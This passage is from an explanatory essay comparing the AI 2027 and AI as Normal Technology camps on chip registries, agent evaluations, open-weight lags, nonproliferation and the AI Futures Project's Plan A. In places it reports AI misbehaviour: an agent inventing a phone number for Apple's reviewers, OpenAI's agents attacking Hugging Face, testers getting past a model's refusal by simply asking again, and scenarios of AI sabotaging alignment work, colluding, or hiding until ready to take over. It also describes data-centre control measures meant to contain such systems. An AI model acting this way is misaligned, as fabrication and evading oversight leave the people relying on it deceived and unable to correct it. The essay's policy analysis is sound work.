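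The second measure is to prepare for an agreement with China, in part by creating a chip registry, a database of powerful AI chips with their locations and owners. Intelligence agencies could start it without anyone's permission, because they can find large data centres by their size and heat. The government would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

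A chip registry would help officials find a hidden data centre, one place where an intelligence explosion might happen in secret. It would help much less with detecting one in a known data centre, because the chips' location may not show whether thousands of AI agents are designing experiments or serving customers. Officials would still need the company to disclose what it was using the chips for.

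The AI Futures Project has long opposed secret development, and its 2025 posts include "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical". Marsh argues that a significant share of AGI development already happens in secret, so a government that doesn't secure oversight soon may lose track of how advanced the best systems are. Marsh also argues that secrecy helps a few people gain too much power. Marsh thinks much of that danger comes from company leaders, but warns that government leaders in a race with China could also claim that national security required them to keep the best models to themselves. By that argument, a classified government programme could add to that danger.

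### The metrics the signatories promised

The signatories end their joint statement by calling for metrics that would distinguish their two futures before either arrives. They say they are working on such metrics together and tell readers to "stay tuned". No title on the AI Futures Project's list of 2025 posts mentions joint metrics. Each side has since published its own measurements and forecasts.

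A metric is useful if AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology predict different results for it. Suppose AI 2027 gave some event an 80% chance and AI as Normal Technology gave it 20%. If the event happened, an observer who started at even odds should now think the AI 2027 forecast 80% likely to be right, because that forecast made the event four times as probable. If the two forecasts had been 95% and 90%, the observer should move only from 50% to about 51%. Most benchmark scores are like the second case, since both AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology expect them to keep rising.

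Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in September 2025 that people disagree about the present as well as the future, including how fast AI is spreading. They planned to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs benchmarks on AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents had reached the level of capability needed to transform a particular field. They consider that level necessary but not always sufficient, so what happened after agents reached it would test their theory. If agents became able to do most of an accountant's work and accounting changed little for years, slow adoption would be the likely reason. Narayanan and Kapoor would have overestimated the barriers to adoption if the profession changed within months.

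### An iPhone app for about $1,000

Their other project is CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a company to train on, which can inflate scores. But an agent can also fail a test for an incidental reason, such as a website's check for robots. CRUX researchers instead give agents a few long tasks in the real world, let people help with incidental problems, and study the records of what the agents did.

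In the first experiment, an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers cared less about the programming than about the work around it, such as obtaining certificates, hosting a privacy policy and getting through Apple's review. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed, and told it they were evaluating it. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work.

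The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, for about $25. It then waited ten days for Apple to approve the app, which Apple did. The agent checked every five minutes, which brought the total cost to about $1,000, even though partway through it found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so one of them had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The researchers intervened five times in all, but four of those were due to Apple's rules or faults in their own setup. The finished app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

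The experiment gives some support to both sides. An agent handled nearly all of a tedious process that nobody had simplified for it, and the researchers warned Apple a month before publication that spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand. But the agent also made up a phone number, which a human developer would be unlikely to do. The signatories expect rare, strange errors of this kind to keep AI out of jobs that demand near-certainty. One run can't show how often such errors happen. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the agent never had to deal with a person who disagreed with it.

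### Can agents do open-ended research?

A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested something much closer to the main dispute. It gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing power to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the original papers weren't public. The researchers call this method a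 shadow evaluation.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The failures came from poor judgement about research. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours, although it had 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that none would work. The setup included an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with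 more than half their model budget unspent.

The researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures. This agent made the opposite mistake with money, though, and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. None of the agents appeared to cheat. Unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

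Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them stricter. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence, and that this could have affected the design. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits what that model can do in AI research. OpenAI has since released the more capable GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

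In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the findings tentative. They accept that AI can speed up research where a computer can check success, such as making models run more efficiently, but they don't expect this alone to produce an intelligence explosion. The AI 2027 authors could reply that if the AI reviewer can reliably recognise bad research, a company could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers, and the agents' weakness at open-ended research might not last long. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but the reviewer never saw a good paper, so they can't say whether it recognised quality or would have rejected anything.

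It also isn't always clear which tasks count as open-ended. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents did far better than two human researchers on an unsolved problem in AI safety, given a similar amount of time. Fist and colleagues cite this as progress on open-ended research, but Kirgis and colleagues class the task as automatically verifiable because a computer scored the result. The two sides would have to settle how to classify this task before they could agree on a metric.

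None of the AI 2027 authors co-wrote either CRUX study. Kokotajlo appears in the acknowledgements of the first, for conversations that informed the project, and Carlini gave feedback on its design. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future evaluations. The AI 2027 authors would be obvious candidates, and a failed shadow evaluation would be much more persuasive if Kokotajlo had helped choose the question and set up the agent.

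### Which signs would separate the two forecasts?

In the table below, "own" means the group has published the prediction, and "inferred" means the prediction follows from the group's other views but the group hasn't clearly stated it.

The most informative sign would be how the pace of progress changes when AI does nearly all of a company's research, but this is also among the hardest for outsiders to see, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Errands are much easier to test, but an agent that books flights perfectly may still be a poor researcher, or vice versa. Shadow evaluations are a reasonable compromise. Anyone with a few thousand dollars, an unpublished paper and willing reviewers can run one, and repeating them with each new generation of models would show whether research judgement is improving as fast as coding.

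| Indicator | AI 2027 authors | Normal-technology authors |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress once AI does the research | Accelerates dramatically (own) | Speeds up on narrow, checkable tasks, but other bottlenecks prevent an explosion (own) |
| Shadow evaluations of new models | Agents write publishable papers by about the end of 2027 (inferred) | Agents improve more slowly here than on checkable tasks (inferred) |
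| Gap between internal and released models | Widens quickly once research is automated (inferred) | Stays modest, because developers must learn from real use (inferred) |
| Predicting elections, or persuading people to act against their own interests | AI clearly beats trained people (inferred) | AI does not do meaningfully better than trained people (own) |
| Booking flights and similar errands | Reliable plausibly by 2030 and probably by 2035 (own) | Likely to take much longer (own) |
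| Human advantage at work | More likely than not, AI matches or beats top people at virtually everything within a decade (own) | People outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years (own) |
| Effects after AI becomes capable enough to transform a field | Follow quickly, led by the most eager adopters (inferred) | Can lag because organisations, laws and habits change slowly (own) |
| Scores on existing benchmarks | Most reach expert level within a few years (own) | The same (own), so this can't separate the forecasts |

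## Why do they disagree about limiting who can obtain powerful AI?

In point 10 of the joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues call the diffusion of AI through the economy "generally good". One reason they give is that seeing how AI performs in ordinary use will help people learn which forecast is right. They also expect AI products to bring immediate benefits, teach people about AI's strengths and risks, and help defenders respond to cyberattacks. But they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

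Point 10 is about products and services, so it doesn't settle who should hold the most capable models. A hospital can send its requests to a company such as Anthropic, which keeps the model on its own computers, or it can download an open-weight model and run it itself. AI has spread to the hospital either way, but in the second case the developer no longer controls the model.

A developer that keeps its model private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. But a hospital that uses a published model can keep patient data on its own computers, adapt the model to its work, and know that nobody will change or discontinue it.

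Some supporters of open weights treat spreading AI and publishing models as the same goal. In a summer 2026 open letter, Microsoft (2026) and other technology companies argued that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector". The signatories of the joint statement could all want AI to spread into every sector and still disagree about who should have the weights.

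### The case against nonproliferation

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the term nonproliferation for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences to build or distribute it, and bans on open-weight models. They think nonproliferation would fail and cause harm, though they understand why it appeals to people who expect superintelligence, since a government could monitor a handful of organisations much more easily than thousands.

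AI as Normal Technology argues that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread, since many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods. A state or a rich company can also easily afford to train a leading model. The paper therefore concludes that nonproliferation would require unprecedented cooperation among almost every capable country.

Training also keeps getting cheaper as algorithms and hardware improve. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost halves every year. After seven years it would cost about $8 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of ordinary data centres instead of a few huge ones. Criminals would ignore the licences, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the same ability out of reach.

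Limiting access would also make society depend on fewer models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it. If a government relied on keeping models secret, a single leak could defeat its main defence. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

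Whether this worry about concentration is justified depends on how far the harm from a bad model can spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten hospitals use AI and any given model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If they all use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail together. If they use ten unrelated models, there is almost no chance that all ten fail, but a 65% chance that at least one does. Variety is therefore safer if a bad model harms only its own hospital, but more dangerous if one bad model can harm everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly thinking of harm that stays local, while people who fear superintelligence are thinking of harm that reaches everyone.

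Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus defences on the practical steps an attacker has to take. Someone who gets advice on bioweapons from an AI model still has to buy materials, find equipment and learn practical skills. Governments can restrict the materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also help against people who got their advice from the internet.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

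Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. They concede that slow diffusion offers little protection from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their case against restrictions depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares.

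They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention doesn't need all three marks to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

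Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how much strict enforcement requires. Nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI, where rivals can match the leaders within months. They also point out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

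But they object to some restrictions less than others. They now call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree. In 2025 they took a harder line, telling policymakers to reject nonproliferation policies, including export controls. They still think chip controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

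The three marks fit restrictions aimed at misuse better than those aimed at loss of control. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, restricting the chatbot's developer burdens someone other than the criminal. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, OpenAI's own agents caused the harm. A law passed by Congress to limit how companies test such agents would respond to harm that had already happened, burden the companies responsible and go through the normal process. Because such a law would have none of the three marks, Kapoor and Narayanan's test allows more rules on AI companies than their rejection of nonproliferation suggests.

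### The AI 2027 side's reply

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, Scott Alexander calls the idea of banning open-source AI while leaving companies alone a "strawman". He thinks hardly anyone in AI safety wants this, and says most proposed regulations have included exemptions for open-source projects. The AI Futures Project expects companies' own models to become dangerous first, so it is happy to focus on those.

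Alexander uses "nonproliferation" to mean rules on what companies may do and treaties between countries, such as one to keep AI chips from rogue states. Limits on the largest companies would, if anything, help open-source developers compete with them. This answers much of the objection about concentration, as long as the rules target the largest companies. A licence that every developer needed could instead favour large companies, which can more easily afford the lawyers.

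Alexander also doubts that wide access makes society more resilient. He asks whether a government that suddenly had to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example shows why a government might want to deal with only a few organisations in an emergency, but Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of a different emergency, in which the few large banks all have the same flaw.

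Alexander's most serious objection is that AI may not work as a defence. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have AI at least as good as the attackers', which makes sense if both sides' systems do what they are told. If both are misaligned, Alexander writes, "then there is no defense". In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, China and the United States rely on AI to defend themselves against each other, but the two AIs make a deal instead. Alexander allows that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned, but fears that all of them will be without a concerted effort to prevent it. In the hospital example, the ten models would no longer be unrelated, because their developers would have trained them in similar ways, so using a variety of models would give little protection.

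Alexander has also disputed the contrast with uranium. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he argues that governments could regulate AI chip factories more easily than factories that make the sedative Xanax, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them. The rules he defends would mostly exempt phones and laptops.

Access to chips limits who can train a leading model, but it matters much less to people willing to wait. Research from August 2025, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that models small enough for consumer hardware lagged the best AI by a year or less. Chip controls might therefore delay the first organisation to build something dangerous without stopping many others from having it later. The main worry in *AI 2027* is the first organisation, since one misaligned superintelligence would be enough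 to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nonproliferation can't last is strongest for the later organisations.

### Chips, theft and open weights

Alexander didn't sign the joint statement, and the three AI 2027 authors who did may not share his views. They have written less about open models than he has. In an online discussion of the scenario, Kokotajlo said that a minor laboratory might publish a model in 2028 as good as OpenBrain's from February 2027. But he expected that by then there would be many superintelligences, which could find and stop anyone using the published model to build a bioweapon. He thought a year's lag would make open models irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, though he stressed that he wasn't confident. His argument also assumes the superintelligences would protect people, which they don't do in one of the scenario's two endings.

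The AI 2027 authors worry more about theft than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Kokotajlo has said that security experts at leading AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated those companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Larsen, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect leaks, but conclude that society should prepare for when a powerful model gets out.

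Alexander took his own, neutral position on open models in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026. He doubts they can last, but he values them as the only kind of AI that users can really own, and he wouldn't spend political capital on a ban. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact after them, so he would push for early action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks this applies to an AI takeover, because a superintelligence planning one would hide until it was ready, but not to criminal hacking, because the first expensive attacks would provoke a response.

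He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, since AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. But he admits that attacks are so rare that there might be none between those two points. To take invented figures, if serious attempts happened at random about once a year and AI took six months to get from the first point to the second, there would be a 61% chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in that time. His plan therefore depends heavily on AI progress being slow enough for a warning to come first, which is a surprising assumption for someone on the AI 2027 side. He thinks more people would attempt attacks as AI made them easier, and that hacking would alarm governments first anyway.

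| Policy | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 side |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Modest, but do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading | Alexander favours treaties that keep chips from rogue states |
| Ban on open-weight models | Against; they cautiously support open releases | Alexander is neutral; Kokotajlo expects open models to matter little in an intelligence explosion |
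| Protection against model theft | Prepare for leaks | Lifland, Larsen and colleagues would slow US companies, partly to leave less to steal |
| Limits on what leading companies develop | Against licences | In favour, along with treaties |

The two groups are therefore closer on open-weight models than their reputations suggest, and furthest apart on limiting the leading companies.

The US has loosened its controls on chip exports. On 13 January 2026 the government formalised its decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A Brookings article defends looser controls by arguing that critics' fears depend on superintelligence being near. Its evidence that AI progress had reached a plateau is out of date, but it is right that the critics' case depends on timing.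 Putting a rival a year or two behind matters far more if someone builds superintelligence in that time than if AI takes decades to change the economy.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can buy "a few months" at most, so it matters how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Recent estimates range from three to seven months:

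| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag of four months is an average since January 2026. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that had no active defenders. One network required a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who just asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model,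 refused a task.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Epoch AI's broader hacking index, the same model was six to seven months behind. The broader index is better evidence because a developer can train a model for one kind of task.

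These estimates compare models by release date, but companies have more advanced models internally, so the gap between open models and the best existing AI is larger than estimated. AISI also warned in July that developers of open models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

Alexander also puts the lag at about six months, so the two sides roughly agree about the present, but they could still disagree about whether the lag will stay that short. Suppose the leading companies double their pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, while open-weight developers continue at the old rate. In a year, the leaders would add two years' progress at the old rate to their six-month lead, while open developers would make only one. Open developers would then need another 18 months to reach the level the leaders had achieved, three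 times the original lag. This fits Kokotajlo's view that open models will fall behind during an intelligence explosion, but it assumes that open developers can't copy the leaders' methods or learn from their models.

### Does distillation keep the gap small?

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, which can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. If open developers keep up mainly through distillation, the leading companies could increase their lead by preventing it, and nonproliferation would look more feasible than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If open developers keep up mainly through their own research, their short lag supports the argument that the knowledge has already spread.

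The dispute became heated in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it was comparable to the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated that it was about six months behind. He also described the White House's accusations that Moonshot had used banned American chips in Thailand and illicitly obtained training data from leading American laboratories.

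According to The Decoder, US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The weak hacking results are only slight evidence for this. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a company that copied their answers might learn little about it, but a company that did all its own research and spent less of it on hacking could get the same results.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the claim that copying explains most of China's progress. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Most or all labs also use distillation, including on their domestic rivals' models. The research figures show that Chinese companies could build strong models without copying, though they can't show how Moonshot built this one.

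Anthropic says that if the United States and its allies stopped both distillation and evasion of chip controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from such a policy. Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* was larger. He suggested that smuggling and theft could shrink China's lag from four or five years to one or two. The best open-weight models are Chinese and already trail by less than that, so either his estimate was too high or China has had more help than he expected.

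If Anthropic is right, governments gain "a few months" when enforcement is weak, and stronger enforcement could gain them more time. They could also strengthen enforcement without banning open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the conduct the US government complained about involved smuggling chips and gaining access to closed models by fraud, which people could do whether or not they published the resulting models. Punishing fraud and smuggling would burden the people responsible, so Kapoor and Narayanan should find it easier to accept than requiring every developer to have a licence.

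### What could a hospital network do with six months?

Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals among the organisations that are poorly defended against AI-assisted hacking. Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in software that a hospital network runs on 12,000 machines. The software's maker takes six weeks to write a fix, and the hospital's technicians can install it on 500 machines a week. An open-weight model able to find the same flaw arrives after the lag has passed. The numbers are invented, but they show what extra months are worth:

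| Lag | Weeks left to install the fix | Unprotected machines at 500 a week | Unprotected machines at 1,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11 | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| 6 months | 20 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 7 months | 24 | 0 | 0 |

If the lag is four months, extending it by two would protect another 4,500 machines, and doubling the technicians would protect another 5,500. Delay and resilience complement each other here, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan can welcome short delays while insisting that the money should go to defence. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. In two weeks, this hospital could update only 1,000 machines, and only if it already had the fix.

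But the table is too optimistic, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw before an open model could find it unaided. When Anthropic gave 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser to Mythos Preview, the model built working attacks from eight of them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had also turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Once the maker in the example publishes its fix, the hospital may have only days to install it, however far behind open models are.

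Most of the benefit of a six-month lead therefore goes to software makers, who can find and fix flaws while few others know about them. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A hospital could best use the time to prepare for flaws nobody has found yet. It could automate its updates, disconnect old scanners that can't be updated, and practise restoring its records from backups.

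Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. This example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but Hugging Face employs many AI experts. A critic quoted in the same article argues that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

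### What could alignment researchers do with six months?

Alexander thinks the six-month lag would help if a company had already aligned its best model, because its AI could use that time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. But he says nobody currently knows how to align AI, and that getting ready for a superintelligence could take years of research. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote and recommends, delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

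In six months, a company that found signs of deception in a model could retrain it with different rewards, check whether the signs returned, and let outside researchers repeat the tests. It would still have little evidence that the new method would work on a much more capable model. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, the company could do five years of research in six months, but it would be relying on AI that it hadn't yet learned to align. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 sabotages this kind of research.

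Researchers also get the six months only if their company stops building more capable models during that time. If it continues, it reaches the danger before anyone else does, however far behind the open-weight developers are. A company six months ahead of open models but two months ahead of another company, as OpenBrain is in *AI 2027*, can stop for only two months before it loses the lead. Banning open-weight models would do nothing about that rival, so *AI 2027* favors limits that apply to all the leading companies at once. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people need to solve alignment before they can use powerful AI safely, so they have much less reason to accept the delay.

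## Would both groups support slowing AI development?

Limiting who can have powerful AI and limiting how fast it advances are separate policies. A government could license three companies and let them race, or it could let anyone build AI up to a certain level and ban anything more advanced. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation is mostly a case against the first policy. Since July 2026 the AI 2027 authors have argued for something like the second, combined with wider access to AI research than exists today. Narayanan and Kapoor have not endorsed a general slowdown, though Narayanan is open to regulating AI research that no longer involves people.

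### What Plan A proposes

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. It is a scenario, like *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation and doesn't expect it to happen. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

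Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors there could ensure that new chips go to licensed customers. The two governments would find existing chips by looking for huge data centres and tracing sales records, then move them to sites with monitoring equipment that both sides can inspect. Alexander thinks the equipment would take a year or two to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

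The AI Futures Project estimates that this process would find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of its chips and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, the team calculates that China would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

Both countries also accept a limit on how capable AI may be, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches top human experts and set vast numbers of copies to work on alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would not be enough for this work, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be. A misaligned system might hide its misalignment until it was too late to fix, and researchers might have to stop and restart several times with a different design.

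Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't wait longer. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, nobody could verify a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to reject nonproliferation, whereas Plan A aims to finish the safety research before that point.

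Plan A also covers what happens if the agreement fails. Both countries might by then have ten or even a hundred times as many chips as when they signed it, so they would race much faster than if they had never stopped. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the computing power that the other has added since the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both could build their new data centres in third countries. Kokotajlo gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

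### How much of the plan is already common ground?

| Part of Plan A | Closest point in the joint statement | What Plan A adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI research | 8 and 11: disclosure, audits and no secret intelligence explosion | Companies publish almost everything except model weights |
| Inspection of data centres | 9: governments that can follow the industry | Rival governments inspect each other's chips |
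| Dozens of companies at the frontier | 10: the spread of AI is generally good | Competitors catch up with the leaders' research, as well as using their products |
| Shared ceiling on capability | None | Both governments stop companies from going above it |
| Ability to destroy computing power | None | Each government can undo the other's progress |
| Handing critical systems to AI around 2040 | Conflicts with the heading of point 7 | Governments act once they are very sure the AI is aligned |

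Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Customers' conversations would stay private. This proposal goes beyond the disclosures in the joint statement, because outsiders could also study a company's experiments and training methods. A company could hardly keep an intelligence explosion secret under such a rule, except in a hidden data centre.

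Publishing research could also speed up AI development. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most AI breakthroughs came from researchers giving away ideas, and that governments should restrict what researchers may tell each other. The project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, and that Plan A slows algorithmic progress in other ways.

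Plan A offers a serious answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restricting AI will concentrate it in a few companies. If the leading companies can't extend their lead by automating AI research and have to publish their methods, others will catch up. Kokotajlo also thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and "saved their own job for last", which is close to the joint statement's support for diffusion. But the plan gives two governments joint control over nearly all the world's AI chips. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the openness but objects that the agreement contains no procedures for making decisions. It is therefore unclear what would happen if, say, China wanted to raise the ceiling and the United States didn't.

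The two sides have also moved closer on control. Alexander, who made the Mossad comparison in 2025, now writes that Plan A's safety in the 2030s depends mainly on control, because the AI may not be fully aligned. Under the plan, guards search people who enter or leave the data centres, network connections are too slow for anyone to copy a model out, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor for suspicious behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many similar methods. Alexander still thinks these methods would fail against a superintelligence, which is why Plan A needs the ceiling.

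The later stages of the plan depart further from the joint statement than the early ones. In Alexander's account, around 2040 governments give aligned AI control over the most dangerous decisions, including the launch of nuclear missiles, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The AI 2027 authors allowed for this in their footnote to point 7, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not join that footnote.

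### Slow compared with what?

Even with the slowdown in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the world changes much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to without one. According to 80,000 Hours, the economy in Plan A is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

If AI as Normal Technology is right, AI won't reach Plan A's ceiling in the mid-2030s, so the ceiling will have no effect. The rest of the plan would still have drawbacks. Governments would be inspecting data centres and controlling chip sales, and a rival country could switch off computers that hospitals and banks might depend on. Alexander admits that if AI is on course for only modest inventions in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters", but people would still have to live with these controls and the risk of a shutdown.

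Plan A is therefore not a low-regret measure. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that people who don't expect it should oppose anything like the plan. He quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think a superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like Lee, who don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied publicly to Plan A, the employees' letter that followed it, or the AI Futures Project's later call for a pause. Their general objections to drastic intervention apply to much of the plan. It has two of their three marks of an extraordinary measure, because it is precautionary and would burden chip buyers who haven't harmed anyone. It wouldn't have the third, bypassing normal government, if Congress approved the deal. Their doubts about estimates of catastrophe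 and about governments' ability to carry out radical measures would also apply to Plan A.

Narayanan and Kapoor would need to revise one argument to support Plan A. They have said that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, while Plan A relies on the claim that chips are one. Plan A expects this bottleneck to last only a few decades, which partly concedes their point. The remaining disagreement is whether a temporary bottleneck is worth using, and that depends mostly on whether superintelligence would otherwise arrive while it lasts.

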